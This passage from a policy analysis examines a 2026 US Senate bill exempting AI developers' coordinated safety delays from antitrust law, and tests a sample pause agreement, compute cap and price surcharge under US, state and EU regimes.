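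The delay clause goes much further, letting companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. It covers any AI, although *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes it as delaying or limiting the deployment of "high-risk AI models". The clause sets no maximum length for a delay, and the exemption has no expiry date.

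The bill protects companies that join an agreement but does not require any company to join. Staying out could therefore remain the most profitable choice, as in the five-company example. Chinese labs could also distil the model of any developer that refused to sign, which would leave a gap in the plan to restrict access to new models.

### Notice without approval

Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

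Nobody has to approve the delay, and the bill has no waiting period, so the companies could start it the same day they send the notice. The notice doesn't have to include the test results that alarmed them, an estimate of the effect on customers, or an end date. The Antitrust Division doesn't have to reply, and the companies keep the exemption if it doesn't. If a state set up the same arrangement, its silence would put the companies' immunity at serious risk, as it did for the title insurers. Congress can set a weaker condition because it is making an exception to its own law.

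The clear advantage of requiring only notice is speed. A developer that finds a dangerous capability on a Friday could agree on a pause with its rivals that weekend. Congress could keep this speed and still require a decision, for example by letting a pause start on notice but end after 30 days unless an official approves it.

The Justice Department would also have to keep the notice secret, and could use it only to seek an injunction under the bill, not to build a criminal case. Some secrecy is sensible, because a notice might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But customers might never learn that several developers had agreed to delay their models. Publishing a short summary once the danger had passed would let outsiders look for suspicious patterns, as the professors did with Nasdaq quotes.

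### Proving an "exclusive purpose"

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies must prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" that the relevant clause describes.

Despite the word "exclusive", the bill allows other purposes as long as they account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. This test works well for an agreement with separable parts. If developers agree to delay a model and also to end student discounts, ending the discounts clearly serves another purpose. The test works less well when the same delay serves two purposes. An executive may sincerely fear a cyberattack and also welcome the chance to save $200 million on training. Judges would have to decide whether the second motive was substantial, probably by reading internal messages.

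This burden protects customers. Private plaintiffs can still sue for treble damages over anything the exemption does not cover. If a developer planned to use safety as a pretext, its employees' written records could expose that.

The burden of proof makes the exemption less useful to honest companies. A judge can seldom dismiss a case early when the defence depends on motive, so the companies might have to hand over documents and go through a trial. Each company also has to prove its own good faith, so an honest developer may have to defend an agreement that other members signed for worse reasons.

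S. 5105 would not help the defendants in Buist, because they gave the Justice Department no notice of the kind it requires.

### The bar on price fixing

One sentence in the bill provides that the exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing markets between competitors, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. But that sentence refers only to "Subsection (a)(1)", the information clause. No equivalent sentence covers the delay clause, subsection (a)(2).

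The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation among the things that stay illegal, but does not mention this difference. The summary is right about open agreements on prices, because the delay clause protects only limits on AI, and a promise to charge at least $70 does not limit the release or use of a model.

But companies can raise prices through an agreement that doesn't mention prices, such as the subscriber cap in the five-company example. Such a cap is literally a limit on the "use" of AI. If the companies notified the Justice Department and proved that they adopted the cap to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, they would be exempt, and customers could not recover any of what the cap cost them.

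Developers can also divide a market by agreeing to limit what they sell. Suppose two developers each sell one model for drug research and another for security testing. They agree that the first will withdraw its drug model and the second its security model, because thieves will then have fewer copies to steal. Each is left with one market to itself. The bar on market allocation would rule this out under the information clause, but under the delay clause the outcome would depend on whether the developers could prove their purpose.

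The sponsors may have left the delay clause out of the bar because the Supreme Court has long defined price fixing to include agreements that raise prices by limiting supply. If the bar covered the clause, a plaintiff could argue that every effective delay is price fixing, and the clause would protect nothing. Congress could avoid this by writing a narrower bar for delays, such as one that forbids any discussion of prices, costs or customers, and any division of products or territories that the safety measure does not require.

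If Congress passed the current text, judges would face two conflicting rules of interpretation. When a statute applies a restriction to one clause and not the next, courts usually presume that Congress intended the difference. But they also read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A judge reading this one narrowly might find that a subscriber cap is not a way of reducing cyber risk, but companies and customers would not know until the question was litigated.

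The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction does not fill the gap. It applies only if the companies fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the agreement is likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance because a pause would let a Chinese lab take the lead. The bill has no provision for a delay that is sincere and reduces risk but harms customers far more than necessary. Under section 708, by contrast, the Attorney General would have to consider milder alternatives before such an agreement could begin.

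The bill's safeguards, taken together, make abuse "highly unlikely", according to an article in Just Security. That seems about right for the information clause but is too optimistic for the delay clause, where the safeguards depend almost entirely on proving motives after the harm has happened.

### Earlier versions and the 2015 cybersecurity law

S. 5105 adapts an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats and help each other respond to them. The 2015 law does not require companies to notify the government. It also has no delay clause, so it can bar price fixing in everything it covers. It further prohibits companies from exchanging customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", and S. 5105 omits both phrases, even from its information clause. Developers discussing a joint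 delay would have to talk about future releases, but an engineer could report a distillation attack without doing so.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had proposed a similar exemption in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His delay clause protects the exchange of "information or assistance" to coordinate strategies for delaying AI, but it does not mention agreements. Developers could therefore discuss a pause safely, but it is unclear whether they could agree to carry one out. The clause is closer to the waiver for conversations that Amodei later requested.

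Latta's version also gives enforcers more power. The companies must notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and they lose their immunity if either determines that they are acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An agency could use this to stop the subscriber cap even if the companies were acting in good faith. The companies would have less certainty, since the text does not require a hearing or make clear whether they would owe damages for what they did before the determination.

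| | Section 708 | 2015 cybersecurity law | Latta amendment | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it protect a joint delay? | Possibly, if it serves national defence | No | Protects talks about one, but perhaps not the agreement | Yes |
| What must happen first? | An official's approval and the Attorney General's written finding | Nothing | Notice to the Attorney General and the FTC | Notice to the Antitrust Division |
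| What does the bar on price fixing cover? | No separate bar; officials review the whole agreement | Everything in the law | The information clause | The information clause |
| Can the public see the agreement? | Normally | No filing to see | No | No |
| Can officials end protection because of harm to competition? | Yes | No | Yes | Not if the companies prove their purpose |

Schiff and Banks at first took the same approach to delays as Latta. Their amendment of 13 July, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints after *Senate Resolution 801*, also protects only information and assistance, but it drops the notice to the FTC. Ten days later, S. 5105 extended the protection to agreements.

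### The defence bill

The amendments were attempts to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Because it nearly always passes, members add proposals to it that might fail alone. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, but the verb in her headline was "sought", which suggests that the exemption did not last.

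By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, banks, utilities and other industries were still urging Congress to use the bill to renew the 2015 cybersecurity law until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The September stopgap had extended that law only to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The law's antitrust exemption, on which S. 5105 is modelled, could therefore expire before Congress votes on the new one.

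As of early December 2026, the AI exemption is not law. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists only one action for S. 5105, its introduction on 23 July. The bill is with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Senator Hawley, who has ruled out any exemption for the AI companies, sits on that committee. A House bill with the same purpose, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the House Judiciary Committee with nine sponsors from both parties. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

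The bill has broad support outside Congress. Its endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump. Google is the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list of endorsers.

### Would guidance be enough?

The Justice Department and the FTC could help without new legislation by replacing the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they withdrew in 2024. The old guidelines did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and described some that they would not normally challenge.

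Several of the public comments on a replacement asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. These comments came from groups that often disagree about regulation, including the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by early August the agencies had issued nothing on AI security.

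Cybersecurity is a useful precedent. In April 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, and Congress passed an exemption for such sharing 20 months later. According to a Just Security article, the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

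Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because they distrusted Congress. One expected a "one-size statutory exemption" to be incoherent and bad for competition. Another feared that new technology would make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. But because guidance is so easy to withdraw, any company that relied on the old guidelines lost them overnight. One respondent wanted neither, and argued for regulating AI before it causes harm. In the published answers, only one expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

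Business review letters are more specific than guidelines, but they usually take months, which is why one of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!) responses". The Justice Department can respond faster. In March 2020 it promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days, and on 4 April, four months before FEMA's section 708 agreement, it cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with FEMA on getting supplies to hospitals.

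A similar fast procedure would suit developers who want to share information about distillation or test each other's models. But the medical distributors were trying to increase the supply of masks, and the Department would find it much harder to write such a letter for companies that had agreed to release less.

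## A sample AI safety agreement tested under each regime

A single safety agreement can contain some clauses that need no government approval and others that most kinds of approval would not protect. Suppose five frontier developers sign an agreement with these clauses:

1. Every developer runs the same tests for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model.
2. Each developer tells the others about accidents and near misses within three days.
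3. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models.
4. No developer uses more than a fixed amount of computing power for training in a year, whatever its tests show.
5. Each developer adds $2 to the monthly price of a subscription and spends the money on safety research.

A government then extends the agreement to every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing power for training, including two that didn't sign it.

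The tests and incident reports leave each developer free to decide what it sells and at what price. The pause and the computing cap limit output, and the surcharge fixes part of the price.

### How the pause would work

The third clause follows Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing, in which developers stop work on the failed model and similar ones until they meet agreed safety thresholds. As Felstead explains, the developers also stop publishing related research during the pause. This keeps a dangerous method from spreading, but also hides it from outside researchers who might find a remedy or show that the danger is smaller than it looks.

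The sample agreement uses the shared-auditor version of the scheme, in which the auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The government's extension works much like a law for the two non-signatories. But the five signatories wrote the terms themselves, so they can't rely on Felstead's view that a legally required pause is safe from antitrust claims.

OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious rival came close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks that a company acting alone may lawfully promise to stop competing, but that working out the details with the rival could create an illegal agreement. Hua and Belfield reach much the same conclusion in their article on EU competition law, *AI & Antitrust*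 (2021).

In Europe, even a pause that rests on public pressure carries some antitrust risk. Hua and Belfield point to a 2016 case in which the European Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the cartel ban by publicly announcing future price increases. If several developers announced that they would pause as long as the others did, the Commission might object on similar grounds.

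### The results

| Route | Common tests | Incident reports | Pause | Computing cap | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government act (US) | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | High risk | Probably illegal | Illegal |
| Approval by one US state | Immune if supervised, but hardly need it | Immune if supervised, but hardly need it | Immune if the statute allows delays and officials decide | Immune on the same terms | Immune on the same terms |
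| Federal supervisor with powers from Congress | Immune if the agency regulates them | Immune if the agency regulates them | Immune if the agency decides | Only if its powers cover computing | Only if its powers cover prices |
| S. 5105 as drafted | Mostly exempt, but may need notice | Exempt for the six listed risks | Exempt after notice, if the developers prove their purpose | Possibly exempt on the same terms | Not exempt |
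| Extension by an EU minister | Lawful if open and fair | Lawful if they reveal no business plans | Probably illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Albany exemption | No, but may not need it | Only protection for staff who report | Only a right for staff to refuse work | No | No |

### Tests and incident reports

Felstead lists seven forms of cooperation between AI developers, and Hua and Belfield assess fourteen. They largely agree about the risks. Developers can usually defend joint testing, incident reports and shared standards if they design them carefully, but will struggle to defend an agreement to hold back research or products.

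Shared tests mainly raise antitrust problems when they exclude someone. Hua and Belfield advise industry bodies to let newcomers help write a standard, or at least to consult them, and to publish the result. A body may require participants to be technically competent, but it should not insist on one company's auditing software if another product works equally well.

They also prefer voluntary standards, but the government's extension makes the tests compulsory. An EU minister would face less legal risk if officials set the tests themselves and gave the two outsiders a fair chance to comply.

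Old incident reports are the safest to share, but recent ones give rivals the most useful warnings and may also reveal what a developer is building. Hua and Belfield suggest publishing reports where possible, or having a third party combine them and remove the names. With only seven developers, engineers could often guess who had the accident even without names. They also suggest a "clean team" that receives the information and uses it only for safety, which would probably work better here.

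S. 5105 would exempt reports about the six risks it lists, and methods of testing for them, from antitrust law. Developers can probably share reports about other harms lawfully without the exemption. But a promise not to release an untested model limits release, so developers should notify the Justice Department before making one.

The Albany exemption adds little, because developers can use it only for what they negotiate with their own employees, such as protection for staff who report incidents. They may not need it for a shared testing institute if the institute's fees hardly affect the price of AI.

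### Who can protect the pause?

A US state could protect the pause with a statute that expressly authorises agreements to delay training or release and leaves the final decision to a state official. The shared auditor can't replace the official, however independent it is, because the state itself must supervise the agreement.

A federal agency could also protect the pause if Congress gave it power over such delays and it used that power. But under the sample agreement, the auditor's notice stops work at all seven developers, including the two that never accepted the auditor's authority. If the agency let the notice take effect without reviewing it, a court might object that a private body was exercising public power.

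The U.S. Senate bill S. 5105 requires written notice "detailing the specific covered artificial intelligence security risk" before a joint delay begins. When the developers sign the agreement, they don't yet know which model will fail which test. A notice that listed every possible danger might not be specific enough, so they would be wise to send a new one before each pause.

The bill would not bind the two outsiders, so the government would need separate legal authority to extend the pause to them.

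In the EU, a minister who extended the pause would probably be strengthening an illegal agreement. The developers could try to justify it under Article 101(3), but Hua and Belfield's analysis of OpenAI's promise describes a "catch-22" in which an agreement to slow down becomes easier to defend, but does less good, as more companies keep racing. A pause that covers every large developer would be harder to defend because it leaves almost nobody racing.

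The developers would also have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, although competition authorities normally expect rivalry to improve products. Hua and Belfield advise companies to cooperate early, because an agreement eliminates more competition when a rival's product is nearly ready. Developers agreeing to a pause often can't follow that advice, since a model may fail its tests just before release.

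### The computing cap and the surcharge

The computing cap has a serious safety argument behind it, because models trained with more computing power are generally more capable, and officials can measure computing power before anyone knows what a model can do. But Hua and Belfield describe computing power as the main cost of AI research, so a cap saves every developer money. It also stops a smaller company from overtaking the leaders by spending more. The Court of Justice rejected the French charge on excess cognac production for a similar reason.

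S. 5105 might protect the cap anyway, because it covers agreements that limit training. The developers could cite the risk that AI will improve itself autonomously, but they would still have to prove that saving money was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose. That would be difficult because the cap applies even when every model passes its tests.

The surcharge is price fixing. If the developers have 100 million subscribers between them, it raises $200 million a month, and no company can win customers by funding its safety work more cheaply. Felstead gives a similar example, in which developers agree not to undercut one another so that they can all afford safety research, and warns that a court could treat such an agreement as illegal per se.

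A state could still protect the surcharge, because state-action immunity does not depend on whether a restraint improves safety. The immunity covered California's raisin programme, which also raised prices. A state legislature that wants to protect only safety measures must therefore write that limit into its statute.

The government could raise the money more simply by charging each developer a fee. Each would then decide for itself how much to pass on to customers.

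The developers should also keep the cap and the surcharge out of the document with the other clauses. Hua and Belfield explain that EU authorities can treat several agreements with a common objective as a "single and continuous infringement". Each participant may then be liable for what the others did, and the fine may be higher. In an American case under S. 5105, a surcharge in the same document would suggest that the developers had a second purpose.

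### One state and a worldwide market

If California approved the pause, the approval would have to cover conduct that affects customers everywhere to be useful. A developer could delay a model's release in California and still sell it in Nevada, but it can't pause only the Californian part of a training run.

California's approval would be a defence to federal antitrust claims, but it would not necessarily stop Texas from suing under its own antitrust statute on behalf of Texans. S. 5105 would offer wider protection because its definition of antitrust law, taken from the 2015 cybersecurity statute, also covers similar state laws.

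Neither would help in Europe. EU competition law can reach any foreign company with customers in the EU, as Hua and Belfield point out. In 1988, the Court of Justice rejected American wood pulp exporters' argument that a US statute exempted their export cartel from antitrust law. The Court reasoned that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both legal systems. It would probably reject the same argument from AI developers with an American exemption.

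### Could federal law override the state?

State approval would be worth little if a federal law overrode the state's statute. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws, but the Trump administration has tried to limit them by other means.

In December 2025, the President ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This seems right about the President's order, which cannot itself repeal a statute. But Colorado replaced its law with a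 milder one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress has become more favourable to state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft proposed overriding them for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted to override them. But none of the three main frontier AI bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

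One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state could not have forced the two outsiders to share incident reports, but it might still have forced them to pause, because the bill did not list pauses.

In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal law does, Broadband Breakfast reports. A law extending a pause would probably qualify, but the case for a law approving a surcharge would be harder to argue.

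All three bills would also let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block the release of dangerous models. If Congress passed one of them, the developers would have much less need for a pause agreement.

### Designing the supervision

Every pause reduces output, so a supervisor can't reject an agreement just for reducing output and has to ask whether the pause restricts more than the danger requires. Felstead proposes a legal exception along these lines, covering only output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, respond to a specific trigger, and go through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

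For the sample agreement, the rules could look like this:

| Rule | Sign of abuse |
|---|---|
| Trigger: only a failed test that officials approved beforehand can start a pause | The developers ask for a new threshold shortly before a rival's launch |
| Necessity: the pause covers only models that need it, and only if no milder measure would work | Models that passed the test remain paused |
| Duration: a pause ends after 30 days unless an official renews it on new evidence | Pauses last equally long for small faults and large ones |
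| Independent evaluators: officials choose who tests each model | Repeat tests by officials show that evaluators were stricter with outsiders |
| Limits on information: developers do not exchange release or price plans | Rivals change launch dates or prices soon after a confidential notice |
| Published reasons: officials explain each decision | The explanation copies the developers' submission |
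| Expiry: the tests expire after six months and the agreement after two years | Officials renew them on old evidence |
| Access: outsiders can join, comment and appeal on equal terms | Outsiders wait longer for a test, or pay far more relative to their size |

The necessity rule depends heavily on what counts as a "similar" model. If a rival's finished model passes the test that another model failed, the supervisor should normally let the rival release it. A half-trained model is harder to judge because it may not show the dangerous capability yet. The supervisor could hold such models for two weeks while evaluators examine them.

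The supervisor should also consider milder measures. Hua and Belfield suggest sharing risky research with a trusted circle, or publishing it with the most dangerous parts removed. Anthropic used a similar approach when it first released Mythos only to trusted partners. If such measures would control the danger, the developers don't need a complete pause.

Each developer should be able to leave the pause as soon as its own model meets the safety threshold. If everyone had to wait for the model that failed, its developer could delay all its rivals by fixing it slowly.

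Congress already has a model for the evaluators in a bipartisan bill from June 2026. Federally licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit frontier developers, and each violation would cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Even a licensed evaluator is not independent if the developers choose it and can replace it, so the supervisor should assign evaluators and pay them from the fee that replaces the surcharge.

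The limits on information conflict with the pause. Hua and Belfield warn against letting developers delay a release that a rival has told them about, but in the pausing scheme, a notice from one developer delays the others. To reduce the risk, the evaluator should send its findings to the official, who would tell the other developers which capability to look for but not anyone's planned launch dates or prices.

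The developers would learn even from this notice that one of their rivals was in trouble. Felstead adds that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer that rival's commercial plans, which is another reason to leave the testing to outsiders.

Publishing reasons would require a change to S. 5105, which keeps the developers' notices secret. Once the danger had passed, officials could publish the length of the pause, the models it covered and the evidence for each renewal.

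### A pause that saves money while prices stay flat

In 2011, the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for a washing powder cartel that grew out of an environmental programme. The manufacturers had worked together on smaller, lighter packs, which reduced their costs, and they agreed not to lower prices. Henkel also took part but was not fined because it had reported the cartel. Hua and Belfield cite the case as a warning that companies with good intentions can end up forming a cartel.

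AI developers could profit from a pause in a similar way. In the earlier example, five companies each have 20 million subscribers who pay $30 a month and cost $10 to serve. If each company also spent $250 million a month on training, its monthly profit would be $150 million. If one company alone cut its training budget by $100 million, its model would fall behind and it would lose 6 million subscribers, reducing its profit to $130 million.

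Then a model fails a test and all five pause, ignoring the two outsiders to keep the sums simple. Each cuts its training budget by $100 million, and nobody loses subscribers because no rival has a better model to offer. The failed model passes a new test after two months, but the developers keep the pause going for six:

| Per company, per month | Before the pause | Months 1–2 | Months 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
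| Price of a subscription | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Subscribers | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Training budget | $250 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Part of that budget spent on repairs, at the company whose model failed | $0 | $60 million | $2 million |
| Profit | $150 million | $250 million | $250 million |

Together, the companies earn an extra $2 billion from the last four months. If subscribers would have paid the same price for the delayed models but valued them at $6 a month more than the old ones, subscribers lose $2.4 billion in value over those months.

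A regulator who checked only prices and subscriber numbers would miss the abuse. The savings don't prove it either, because the companies saved just as much in the first two months, when the pause was justified. The best evidence is that the pause continued after repair spending had collapsed and the model had passed its new test. The supervisor should therefore collect test dates, repair budgets and records of computing use every month. Board papers that forecast savings from a longer pause would also suggest abuse, as would a decision, made before anyone had asked to renew the pause, to rent out idle chips for several months.

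The supervisor also needs a comparison group, like the one economists used to study hospital mergers. Developers below the size threshold, or in countries it doesn't cover, could show how quickly models would have improved without the agreement. The comparison would be rough, since those developers have less money and may copy the leaders.

The companies might reply that they had only postponed their spending. This could be true of a single model, so the supervisor should track their budgets for a year or two after the pause. If every later model also arrives four months late, the companies will never spend the money they saved.

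The supervisor could remove most of the incentive by requiring each company to pay its savings into an independent fund for safety research. In the example, monthly profit during the pause would return to $150 million, and no company would gain by prolonging it. The supervisor should measure savings against audited spending from the months before the pause, because measuring them against planned budgets would give companies a reason to understate their plans.
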